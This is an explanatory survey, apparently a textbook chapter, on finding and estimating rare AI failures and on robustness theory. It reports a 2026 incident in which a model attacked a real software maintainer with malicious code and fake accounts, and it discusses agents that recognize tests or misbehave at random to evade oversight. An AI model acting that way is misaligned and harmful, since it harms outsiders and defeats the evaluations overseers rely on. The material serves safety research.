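None of the defenses for KataGo stopped every new attacker, but they did increase the compute needed for a successful attack. Against the undefended program, an attacker trained for 2,223 GPU-days won 97% of games at 4,096 visits. Against the nine-round defense, the first outside attacker trained for 1,401 GPU-days and won 4% at that setting before its progress stalled. The last attacker in the series won 59% after a total of 7,337 GPU-days of training, more than three times the original attack's total. This is a real gain because it rules out attackers who lack that much compute or the expertise to use it.

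The percentages somewhat understate the attacks' compute relative to the defense's, because the nine-round program's total includes about 21,700 GPU-days that KataGo had already used before the defense began. The nine rounds and the original attacker they started from took about 6,600 GPU-days. The first outside attacker's compute is 21% of that smaller number, compared with 5% of the total.

Attackers can also save money by building on each other's work. The attacker that won 75% of games against the May 2024 version needed only 293 GPU-days on top of its predecessor's. Only finding an attack is expensive. Once the cyclic strategy was public, people could play it by hand. If a prompt injection costs $10,000 to discover and works on a million copies of an email agent, the discovery cost is one cent per target.

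Training against an attacker looks more promising when the defender can respond quickly, because an attack can take more compute to find than to fix. Tseng and colleagues spent an average of 568 GPU-days per round on finding an attack and 31 on training KataGo to resist it. They suggest that a defender could keep updating while in use, so that an attacker never has a fixed version to study. Someone who runs a Go server can do this easily, since they would lose only a few games before noticing each new attack. A company whose agents handle email may also manage it, if it detects the first successful attacks and retrains before many users are affected. The approach fails where the first successful attack does irreversible harm.

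## How can failures too rare to appear in testing be found or estimated?

Developers need to find failures before release when the first one in use could do irreversible harm. They usually run the agent many times under the nominal distribution and count its failures, but an agent that never fails in these runs can still have a failure rate above zero.

### What a clean test record allows

Suppose an agent fails with probability $p$ in each episode, independently of the others. It then gets through $n$ episodes without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

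$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After 3,000 test episodes without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering that upper limit to one in a million takes three million episodes without a failure.

The episodes also have to be independent. If the delivery robot makes 100 trips in each of 30 buildings, and its failures depend mainly on the building, the 3,000 trips provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials, and the bound is close to 10%. Conditions in use must resemble those in the test, too. If failures can be ten times as likely in use, the bound of 0.1% becomes 1%. Developers who fix every failure and repeat the same episodes until the agent passes them all can't apply the formula to the final run, because they have fitted the agent to those episodes.

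*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) considers a company that thinks one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to drive at least 100 million test miles to be reasonably confident that its car is worth releasing. For 95% confidence, it would need about 300 million accident-free miles, by the $3/n$ rule.

They found the same difficulty in a simulator, where they trained agents to keep a humanoid body standing. After fewer than 300,000 training episodes, the median agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. A test of 300,000 random episodes would still have a 6.5% chance of recording no falls, and most tests are much shorter than training. When they compared 50 versions of the agent by random testing, 36 never fell, so the test could not rank those 36.

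### Importance sampling

Testers see more failures if they concentrate on difficult situations, but the share of failed tests then overstates the failure rate. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each result. The testers draw situations from a test distribution $T$ and calculate

$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{T(x_i)}\,c(x_i),$$

where $P$ is the nominal distribution and $c(x_i)$ is 1 if the agent failed in situation $x_i$ and 0 otherwise. A situation that is 1,000 times as common in the test as under $P$ counts for a thousandth.

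Suppose the delivery robot meets ice on one trip in 10,000, falls on 1% of icy trips and never falls otherwise. Its failure rate is one in a million. In 10,000 ordinary test trips, it would meet ice about once and have a 1% chance of falling. If the testers instead put ice on half of the 10,000 trips, they see about 50 falls. Each fall has a weight of $0.0001/0.5=0.0002$, so the estimate is

$$\frac{50\times0.0002}{10{,}000}=10^{-6}.$$

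Seeing 50 falls in ordinary testing would take about 50 million trips.

The estimate is correct on average as long as $T$ gives some probability to every failure possible under $P$. But a single estimate can be far too low if some failure is rarer under $T$ than under $P$. Suppose the robot also falls whenever a dog runs in front of it, which happens on one ordinary trip in 100,000 but only one test trip in a million. The true failure rate is now 11 in a million. About 99% of the time, no dog appears in the 10,000 test trips, and the testers still get an estimate of about one in a million. In the remaining 1%, one fall with a weight of 10 raises the estimate to about one in 1,000.

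Uesato and colleagues show that the variance of the estimate is lowest when the test distribution $T(x)$ is proportional to $P(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $f(x)$ is the chance that the agent fails in situation $x$. Situations where the agent fails 100 times as often should therefore become only 10 times as common relative to the rest. To use this rule, testers need to know roughly where the agent fails.

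### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

An agent that fails once in 110,000 episodes provides too few failures to learn from. Uesato and colleagues instead learned from earlier versions of the agent, which had failed more often. During the agent's training, they recorded each starting condition, how far training had progressed and whether the agent failed. They then trained a second network on these records to predict failure, without running new test episodes to train it.

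To find a failure, the program drew many starting conditions from the nominal distribution, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. To estimate the failure rate, it used the predictions to choose a test distribution for importance sampling. The researchers tested both procedures on the humanoid and on a simulated car that had to follow randomly generated tracks without hitting a wall. The table gives the number of episodes each procedure needed, and the figures for finding a failure are medians over five agents.

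| Task | Random testing | With the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Car: find one failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid: find one failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Car: estimate the failure rate | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid: estimate the failure rate | 510,000 | 15,000 |

For the median agent, the search needed 198 times fewer episodes to find a failure on the driving task and 3,100 times fewer on the humanoid task. On the humanoid task, it took six minutes instead of 77 hours, not counting the 70 minutes needed to train the predictor. Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, took 14 times fewer episodes on the driving task and 34 times fewer on the humanoid task. These savings are smaller because one failure is enough to show that an agent is unsafe, while an estimate has to account for all the ways it can fail.

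The method relies on the final agent failing in ways similar to its earlier versions. If training removes the old weaknesses and introduces a new one, the predictor may steer the tests away from it. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running random tests, which at most doubles the amount of testing but is unlikely to find a very rare failure. Their program also tested the agent only on situations from its training distribution, whereas many attackers trained to improve an agent go outside it.

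### Estimating without a failing input

Importance sampling needs at least one failure, which testers sometimes cannot produce. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could write fake news articles from 2032, but a capable model may detect from inconsistencies that they are fake.

Suppose a program misbehaves whenever a cryptographic hash of its input begins with 60 zeros in binary. The hash is a scrambled number that is easy to compute from the input but hard to reverse, so finding an input that causes the failure would take about $10^{18}$ attempts. Yet anyone who reads the program can estimate its failure probability as $2^{-60}$ by treating the hash as random.

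Alignment Research Center wants to make similar estimates for neural networks under a red team's input distribution, even if the team never finds a failing input. In its illustration, a detector flags an action as catastrophic only if the action's internal representation is too large in 20 directions at once. If researchers find a feature of the model behind each direction, and each feature is active on 1% of inputs, they can multiply the probabilities and get $(1/100)^{20}=10^{-40}$. No search would turn up such an input, but the calculation shows how the catastrophe could happen. (The organization admits that it doesn't yet know how to build a suitable detector.)

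Its proposed method, layer-by-layer activation modeling, follows the whole distribution of inputs through the network. Activations are the numbers that each layer passes to the next. The steps are:

1. Describe the input distribution with a simple formula, such as a bell curve in many dimensions.
2. Calculate which distribution of the same simple kind best matches the activations after the first layer.
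3. Repeat this for every later layer, treating the model and the catastrophe detector as one long network.
4. Read off the probability that the last layer signals a catastrophe.

Developers could then train the model to lower this number without ever seeing a failing input.

Alignment Research Center considers this framework fundamentally flawed for two reasons. One is that it discards information about how the network computed its activations. Suppose the first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no property of the input, and the second layer computes the same property again and checks that the answers agree. The answers always agree, but the approximation treats them as independent coin flips, so it estimates a 50% chance of agreement.

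The second flaw concerns combinations of activations that no input could produce. If the approximation gives them some probability, a network that checks its own activations for consistency will seem to fail those checks sometimes, and the estimate can be wrong by any amount. If the approximation excludes them, it corresponds exactly to some distribution of real inputs, and its estimate is above zero only if that distribution includes a failing input. Getting a positive estimate is then as hard as the original search for a failing input. For example, suppose a function with $N$ possible inputs is equally likely to have no failing input or exactly one. The sensible estimate is $1/(2N)$, but the method can't return a positive number unless the failing input exists. The organization hopes to base estimates on summary properties of the activations, such as averages, without specifying a full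 distribution over them.

Even a perfect estimate would depend on the distribution that researchers choose. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that, because of distribution shift, its estimates might provide very little information about the chance of a catastrophe in practice. For instance, a model could cause a catastrophe only after it sees the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that someone might solve later. If the red team's methods can't produce that solution, the estimate won't account for this failure. Adding random noise to the inputs would widen the distribution, but most of the added inputs would be unrealistic.

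An audience member asked Hilton why a probability under an ordinary distribution should indicate anything about an adversarial one. He answered that adversarial training has the same problem, since somebody has to think of plausible situations. He hopes that a distribution is easier to construct than a single convincing input. For example, testers who don't know who will be president in 2032 can generate articles with randomized names and other details, so that a small share of them would convince the model.

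### Experiments on small transformers

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* tested such methods on models with one, two and four layers. As a stand-in for a catastrophe, it used cases where the model's top prediction was one particular token (a word or part of a word). The researchers measured how likely each token was to be the top prediction, using about 4.3 billion samples, and chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so random sampling would usually find no examples.

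The best activation-based method recorded the final activations for those 65,000 or so inputs and split each record into two parts. It then combined every first part with every second part, which gave 4.3 billion artificial records, and counted how many would produce the token. The method treats the two parts as independent, although they are only uncorrelated. It beat random sampling, but importance sampling did better. The experiments were easier than real cases because the researchers drew each input token independently and the "catastrophe" was a single token, which a simple filter could block.

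Many of the estimates were exactly zero. Before comparing the methods, the researchers adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) instead score the raw estimates with a measure that gives an estimate of zero a large but finite penalty. They note that, for the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no triggering input and returns zero, which is no more informative than a test that finds no failures.

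Their own method reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. It samples activations, keeps those closest to producing the token, makes new variations of them and repeats. If each stage keeps the closest 10%, nine stages reach an event with a probability of one in a billion. When underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, this method beat the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer one. When underestimates counted much more, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate, a bias that a developer auditing for catastrophes may well prefer.

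In October 2025, Hilton still considered importance sampling the leading method, and Alignment Research Center had gone back to simpler networks with random weights. For a one-layer network of this kind, the team had proved that its method's accuracy improves with computation at least as fast as random sampling's. Hilton expects trained networks to be much harder, because training gives them structure that the method has to find. He conjectures that structural analysis can estimate any quantity at least as well as sampling can, if someone points out the relevant structure. For a model with a hidden trigger, however, finding that structure may be the main difficulty.

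### Forecasting from small evaluations

A language model can respond differently each time it gets the same query, so one safe response doesn't show that the query is safe. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) therefore uses the probability that a query produces a given harmful behavior. Even if 1,000 queries produce no failures, these probabilities can show whether the most dangerous query had a 10% chance of producing the behavior or a one-in-a-million chance.

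They found that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably with the number of queries. Suppose the most dangerous 1% of queries have a probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and the most dangerous 0.1% at least $10^{-4}$. Making the queries ten times rarer has moved the exponent a third closer to zero, from −6 to −4. If this continues, the exponent will be −2.67 for the most dangerous 0.01% and −1.78 for the most dangerous 0.001%, so the worst of 100,000 queries should have a probability of about 1.7%. The actual method fits the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the evaluation.

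The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, but the largest errors were for tiny probabilities. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

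They also forecast how often queries would cross a set danger threshold that no evaluation query had crossed. With 1,000 evaluation queries, the forecasts were off by a factor of about six on average. Harm can also become likely without any single dangerous query, because small probabilities add up over many queries.

In another experiment, the model answered multiple-choice questions about power-seeking, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under many system prompts (standing instructions from a developer). Estimates of the highest probability of a harmful answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error was 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the evaluation had made the harmful answer the more likely one.

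Jones and colleagues did not check their forecasts at the scale of the billions of queries a popular model receives, and they assumed that queries in evaluation and later use come from the same distribution. An attacker who adapts to the model violates this assumption, as does a model that can distinguish evaluation from real use.

### When an agent can recognize a test

Suppose an agent never misbehaves when it recognizes a test, and otherwise misbehaves with probability $p$. If it recognizes a share $r$ of the tests, its measured failure rate is $(1-r)p$. If it passes 3,000 tests but recognizes 99% of them, only about 30 are informative, and the upper bound on its failure rate in use is about 10%, rather than the 0.1% it would be if it had recognized none. If it recognizes every test, passing them all puts no bound on its failure rate in use.

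The Alignment Research Center points out that a deceptive agent could avoid detection without recognizing tests. It could misbehave at random, rarely enough to get through training but often enough to do so eventually in use. If it misbehaved in one of every million runs on average, it would have a 0.3% chance of being caught in 3,000 tests and a 63% chance of misbehaving at least once in a million uses.

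An incident during a cybersecurity test in July 2026 led to a detailed study of recognition. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reports that this supply-chain attack, which targets software that others rely on, caused no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of the 43 test runs. The testers had deliberately given it internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards.

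In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then built 100 simulated scenarios for the institute and tested eight models. Each model had a cybersecurity challenge with a stated target but could attack an outsider instead. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason in its written reasoning.

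| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

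Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests. GPT-5.5 had a clean record, but it held back mainly because of practical barriers, so it might attack if attacking were easier.

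Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse, because a model that treats everything as simulated may be more likely to attack. GPT-6 Astra described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of its runs, so its rate of 32% may not apply to real systems. But in the July incident, Mythos 5 attacked a real maintainer while describing them as simulated. The researchers therefore recommend treating misbehavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model describes the situation as a simulation.

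Asking a model about a situation doesn't reliably show how it would act there. The researchers replayed the July incident with a simulated internet and edited Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work to include as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With enough of these edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

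## Could an agent be robust under every distribution, and does it need to be?

Designers and testers have to decide in advance which conditions to consider, and the agent may then meet others. They can't avoid this choice by requiring the agent to cope with literally every distribution, because no agent can. If every door in a building is locked, no policy earns anything there, so the worst-case return over any set that includes that building is zero.

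Regret avoids this difficulty because it compares the agent only with what was attainable, but no agent can keep its regret low in every environment. Suppose two buildings look the same from outside. In one, the left door leads to full reward forever and the right door leads to a room with no reward and no exit. In the other, the doors are swapped. Whichever door a robot picks, it loses everything in one of the two buildings. If it tosses a coin, it loses half the reward on average in each. A more intelligent robot would do no better, because it has no way to tell the buildings apart before choosing.

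### No free lunch

Even without traps, learning works only if the environment has some regularity. Suppose the delivery robot passes ten pairs of doors, and exactly one door in each pair is open. That allows $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible buildings. If the left door was open in the first nine pairs, two possible buildings remain, one with the left door open in the tenth pair and one with the right. If all 1,024 buildings were equally likely at the start, the left door is now open with probability one half, so the robot's experience doesn't help it choose. A rule that always tries the side that has never worked does as well on average as any other.

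The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, generalize this example. They show that every learning method does equally well on cases it has not seen, when performance is averaged over all possible problems with equal weights.

The argument depends on weighting all buildings equally, which makes a building with every left door open exactly as likely as any other particular arrangement. Suppose architects instead put all the open doors on one side half the time (left and right equally often) and otherwise choose among the 1,024 buildings at random. If the first nine open doors are on the left, the tenth is too with probability 99.8%. The theorems therefore allow an agent to do well in all the environments its owner cares about, if those environments share something that the agent can learn or its designers can build in.

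Dropping equal weights still does not produce a policy that is best everywhere. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that every policy is Pareto optimal over the set of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. To show that a sensible policy does not dominate a foolish one, they take a situation where the two choose different actions and construct an environment that leads there. The environment then gives full reward forever if the agent takes the foolish policy's action, and none otherwise. Such an environment needs only a few states, so even a fairly small set of environments can include it.

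### A prior that covers everything

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which gives each environment a probability before any evidence, and updates these probabilities as it observes. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, is a Bayesian agent with a universal prior, meaning one that gives positive probability to every computable environment. It picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Nobody can run AIXI, because it is not computable, but it is a good test of whether a distribution that includes every computable environment is enough for robustness.

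Universal priors usually favor environments that short programs can simulate. A program's length depends on the programming language, or formally on the universal Turing machine. When the task is only to predict a computable sequence, changing the language adds at most a constant number of errors. But Leike and Hutter show that an unlucky choice of language can cause an agent that takes actions to fail badly.

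Their "dogmatic prior" can make AIXI follow almost any policy, even one that predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly. Tossing a coin would get half the bits right. The prior gives 99% probability to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows this policy, but never gives reward again once it deviates. It spreads the other 1% over all computable environments in the usual way. If rewards run from 0 to 1, deviating is worth at most 0.01 and following the policy is worth about 0.33, so the agent follows it. The agent never discovers its mistake, because the two parts of the prior make identical predictions until it deviates.

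Accepting only languages that can simulate an ordinary language with a short program would not rule out this dogmatic prior, because its language needs only about seven bits to do so. Leike and Hutter also consider requiring a short translation in the other direction, but someone would still have to choose the ordinary language that the others must resemble.

The dogmatic prior has full support, so the failure comes from how it weights environments, not from ruling any out. If an environment has prior probability $w$, a policy's regret there can be up to $1/w$ times its average regret under the prior, so a low average barely limits regret in that environment when $w$ is one in a million.

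There are exceptions. The threat of lasting punishment has no effect on an agent that cares only about its next reward. A sufficiently farsighted Bayesian agent also approaches the best policy in Markov decision processes where it can always get from any state to any other. For the general case, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes Thompson sampling as a remedy. The agent draws an environment at random from its current beliefs and acts as though that one were real, which makes it explore.

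But exploration has its own dangers. Leike and Hutter point out that one agent with a proven guarantee of this kind has to take actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. Such guarantees also concern only the long run, and an agent can satisfy them by walking into a trap, because once it is in a room with no reward and no exit, no other behavior would earn more.

### Dynamics that an opponent can change

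So far the environment was unknown but fixed. An opponent might also change the dynamics between episodes, and theorists then compare the agent with the single policy that would have done best over all of them. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, prove that with $A$ actions, $H$ steps per episode and $K$ episodes, the regret of every algorithm can be as large as a constant times

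$$\sqrt{A^{H}K}.$$

They credit *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (2020) with the version for two actions.

Their example works like a combination lock. Each step has a good room and a bad room, and the robot stays in the good one only by making the correct move. After one mistake, it is in the bad room until the episode ends. The opponent swaps the rooms' labels at random at every step, so the robot cannot tell which one it is in. It gets information only at the end, when it suffers a loss with probability one half, or slightly less if every move was correct. It can do no better than treat each complete sequence of moves as a separate option and estimate its average loss by trying it repeatedly.

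With two actions and 20 steps there are 1,048,576 codes, and the bound is $1{,}024\sqrt{K}$. The average regret per episode is therefore about $1{,}024/\sqrt K$, leaving out the constant. It takes about 105 million episodes to bring this down to 0.1, and about 10 billion to bring it down to 0.01. Each additional step doubles the number of episodes needed.

The problem is far easier when the dynamics stay fixed and the opponent controls only the losses. *Closing the Horizon Gap in Policy Optimization for Adversarial MDPs* (2026) gives an algorithm whose regret grows roughly like $HS\sqrt{AK}$ for $S$ states. Going from 20 to 40 steps doubles that bound, or quadruples it if the number of states also doubles, while the same change multiplies the lower bound for changing dynamics by 1,024.

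The exponential growth also depends on what the agent observes. If the robot could inspect the full dynamics after each episode, it could read the code from them. Schlisselberg and colleagues prove that regret is then polynomial in the length of the episode, even if the agent observes only its own losses. Such feedback is plausible in a simulator but rare elsewhere. Earlier work had also shown that no computationally efficient algorithm can keep regret low against fully adversarial dynamics, whatever the agent observes.

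Few real systems, however, are vulnerable at every step. In a network, for example, attackers may be able to reach only one router. Schlisselberg and colleagues let the opponent control only $\Lambda$ of the $H$ steps and keep the dynamics fixed at the others. Their algorithm separates what stays the same between episodes (how likely the agent is to reach a state, given what happened at the vulnerable steps) from what the opponent can change. Regret is then exponential only in $\Lambda$. With two actions and two vulnerable steps out of 20, the exponential factor that the actions contribute under the square root is $2^3=8$ instead of $2^{20}$.

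Each additional vulnerable step multiplies the leading term of the bound by a factor that depends on whether the vulnerable steps are consecutive and which policies the agent is compared with. In a problem with 100 states and two actions, the factor is about 141 if the steps are scattered and about 14 if they are consecutive. If they are consecutive and the agent is compared only with policies that ignore the past, the factor is 1.4, but the algorithm for that case is computationally inefficient.

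These results assume that the agent knows which steps are vulnerable. If it doesn't, it can run a separate copy of the algorithm for each possible set of vulnerable steps and learn which copy to trust. With two vulnerable steps out of 20, that takes 190 copies. Total regret over $K$ episodes then grows like $K^{2/3}$ instead of $K^{1/2}$. Ignoring other factors, the average regret per episode after a million episodes is of order 0.01 instead of 0.001. Schlisselberg and colleagues doubt that $K^{2/3}$ is the best possible rate.

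Small changes at every step call for a different analysis. *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm whose regret is about $\sqrt K$ plus a measure of how much the dynamics change in total. This guarantee is good against slight drift, but it is no longer useful if an opponent completely controls even one step in every episode, a case the 2026 algorithm can handle.

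A further problem arises when an opponent reacts to the agent, because ordinary regret can then compare the agent's reward with one it could never have earned. Suppose a saboteur wets the ramp whenever the delivery robot plans to use it. The robot takes the lift 1,000 times and earns 95 each time, while the ramp stays dry. Ordinary regret counts five missed points per trip, but the ramp would have been wet if the robot had used it. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) uses policy regret, which compares the agent with each fixed policy under the responses that policy would have provoked. By this measure, the robot has no regret.

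### Planning for the worst of what is unknown

An agent can also aim for less than full knowledge of its environment. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, starts from the observation that the real world is too complicated for any agent's hypotheses to describe fully, partly because it contains the agent. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis describes only part of the world. For example, "the ramp is slippery on at most 3% of trips" doesn't specify when or why. Each hypothesis therefore corresponds to a set of distributions. The agent evaluates a policy by its worst expected return within that set, much as in a robust Markov decision process, but it can still assign ordinary probabilities to several hypotheses and learn which ones fit.

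*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) measures regret in this setting against the best return that a hypothesis guarantees. If the robot's hypothesis about the ramp is true, the standard is 97, even if the ramp is dry all year. Lowering the standard in this way avoids the no-free-lunch problem, but it still requires some hypothesis to be true.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first working agent of this kind, for problems without states. When they gave it only ordinary probabilities, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent, as the theory requires.

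They then had it choose between two arms (options with random rewards) whose reward probabilities could change at every step. The probability was between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The agent always chose arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4, compared with 0.3 for arm 1. Its regret is at most 0.3 per step, while that of a Bayesian agent convinced that arm 1 is better can reach 0.5. But the researchers had picked Bayesian agents with extreme beliefs, and they acknowledge that one with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2.

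Another test used Newcomb's problem, in which the environment depends on the agent's policy. A transparent box contains \$1, and an opaque box contains \$10 if a predictor expects the agent to take only the opaque box. Taking only the opaque box is better on average if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and the agent switched to doing so at that threshold. The agent was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

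In the most informative test, one arm gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent did not know which was which. In "risky" worlds, the 70% arm was also a trap, with a small chance of losing 1,000. The Bayesian agent assigned a prior probability to being in a risky world, while the infra-Bayesian agent planned for the worse case. The table shows results for agents that always took the action they currently rated highest.

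| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent that wrongly expected safety, but no better than one with an accurate prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution led to a regret of 39.6. The arms there differ by 0.4 per pull, so it chose the worse arm 99 times. These results are good evidence that pessimism helps in dangerous worlds, but weaker evidence for the infra-Bayesian method in particular, because a Bayesian agent with a suitably pessimistic prior might have done just as well.

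Aryal and colleagues have not yet extended the agent to decisions over several steps, and its regret still grows in proportion to time. The general guarantees that researchers can currently prove for such agents are also "pretty weak", according to *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*.

### What an agent must know to adapt widely

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that adapts to a very wide range of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. A causal model describes which variables influence which others and how strongly, so an agent can use it to predict the effects of interventions.

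Suppose the delivery robot has learned that ramps with a warning sign are slippery. This rule works until the building's manager removes all the signs. The robot then has to know that water causes both the slipping and the signs, so removing a sign does not dry the floor.

The theorem holds under these conditions:

- The agent's decision does not change the part of the environment that determines its reward. Classifying an image qualifies, while a Markov decision process, where actions change the state, does not.
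- The best policy depends on the distribution, so some shifts require different behavior.
- The agent's regret is at most $\delta$ after every "local intervention" on any variable in the environment, and after every random mixture of such interventions. A local intervention sets or alters a variable by a fixed rule that ignores the other variables.
- The agent receives a description of the shift and does not retrain. (An agent that copes without the description also qualifies.)
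- The environment is not one of a vanishingly small set of exceptions in which effects cancel exactly.

If $\delta$ is zero, the agent's choices determine the whole causal model of everything that influences the reward. If $\delta$ is small, the model recovered from those choices may lack some weak causal links, and the errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to $\delta$.

The proof recovers the model from the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose the robot knows that rain will wet the ramp with probability $q$, and that a dry ramp is never slippery. As $q$ rises, the robot switches from the ramp to the lift at $q=0.25$. With the returns used earlier, it is best to switch when the chance of slipping reaches 5%, so the robot must be acting as though a wet ramp is slippery 20% of the time. Repeating this with other mixtures of interventions reveals the rest of the model.

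The result also limits how robust an agent can be. Ordinary observations often fit several causal models, such as one where X causes Y and one where Y causes X. If the training data can't determine which is right, no training method can produce an agent that handles all the shifts in the theorem. Conversely, Richens and Everitt prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find a good policy after any known shift of this kind. These results imply that a robust agent's choices carry the same information as a causal model, but not that the agent contains a recognizable diagram of causes.

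Later work has relaxed some of the conditions. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the theorem in 2025 to sequential tasks in which the agent's actions affect the environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires low *average* regret over a family of tasks instead of low regret after every shift. In these tasks, the agent bets on whether an action will have a certain effect more than $k$ times in $n$ attempts, and its bets reveal the probabilities it is using. With $n=10{,}000$ and an average regret of 2%, the average error in those probabilities is at most about five percentage points.

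The weaker assumption gives a weaker conclusion. As Nayebi notes, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must represent distinctions that its tasks never test. *General agents contain world models* (2025) finds that an agent which looks only one step ahead can be optimal without learning the transition probabilities. An agent that is robust to a few kinds of shift may therefore know only the parts of the causal model relevant to those shifts.

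### Does safety require the worst case?

An agent may be safe under every distribution even if it can't perform well under all of them. Some alignment researchers distinguish between benign and malign failures. In a benign failure, the agent is incompetent. It may act erratically in a new situation, or an attacker may exploit its mistakes. In a malign failure, the agent remains competent but pursues a goal that nobody intended, as the CoinRun agents did when they ran past the coin. On this view, only malign failures call for a worst-case guarantee.

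The impossibility results above do not apply to this demand, because they concern reward. A robot that stops whenever it is unsure will not skillfully pursue the wrong goal in any building, though it will earn no reward in many of them.

Malign failures may also be easier to detect before they happen. Training makes a part of a network competent only if that part affects what the network does on the training data. A malign failure needs competence, so it has to use parts that are already active during training. Researchers who understood those parts might discover the problem without finding the input that triggers it. But this would require a much better understanding of networks than researchers have now.

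The distinction is less clear for capable agents that other people can manipulate. An email agent that falls for a prompt injection has failed through gullibility, which counts as benign, but it then pursues the attacker's goal with all its skill, and the victim may not care about the difference. The two cases still differ because the gullible agent does no such harm until someone attacks it, and developers can limit what it can do before then.

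FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, raises another difficulty in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). It agrees that an aligned agent with exploitable weaknesses isn't necessarily dangerous. But developers often train or check an agent with the help of other models, such as a reward model that scores its answers. Training then favors any answer that scores highly, including those the reward model overrates. A benign mistake in the helper model can therefore produce a malign goal in the agent. FAR.AI guessed that there was a 20% chance that researchers would make AI systems adversarially robust before transformative AI arrives, and a 35% chance that they never would. It used a lenient standard for robustness, which only required that attacks not cause catastrophes.

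A similar worry applies to an agent that plans by searching for the plan with the highest estimated value, since some plans score highly only because the estimate is wrong. Suppose one plan in a million is terrible but gets the top score. An agent that considers a single random plan has a one-in-a-million chance of choosing a terrible one, but an agent that takes the highest-scoring of ten million is almost certain to choose one. The search finds errors in the estimate as an attacker would, even though nobody intended harm. Some researchers conclude that an agent's values have to withstand adversarial search even if the agent never meets an adversary.

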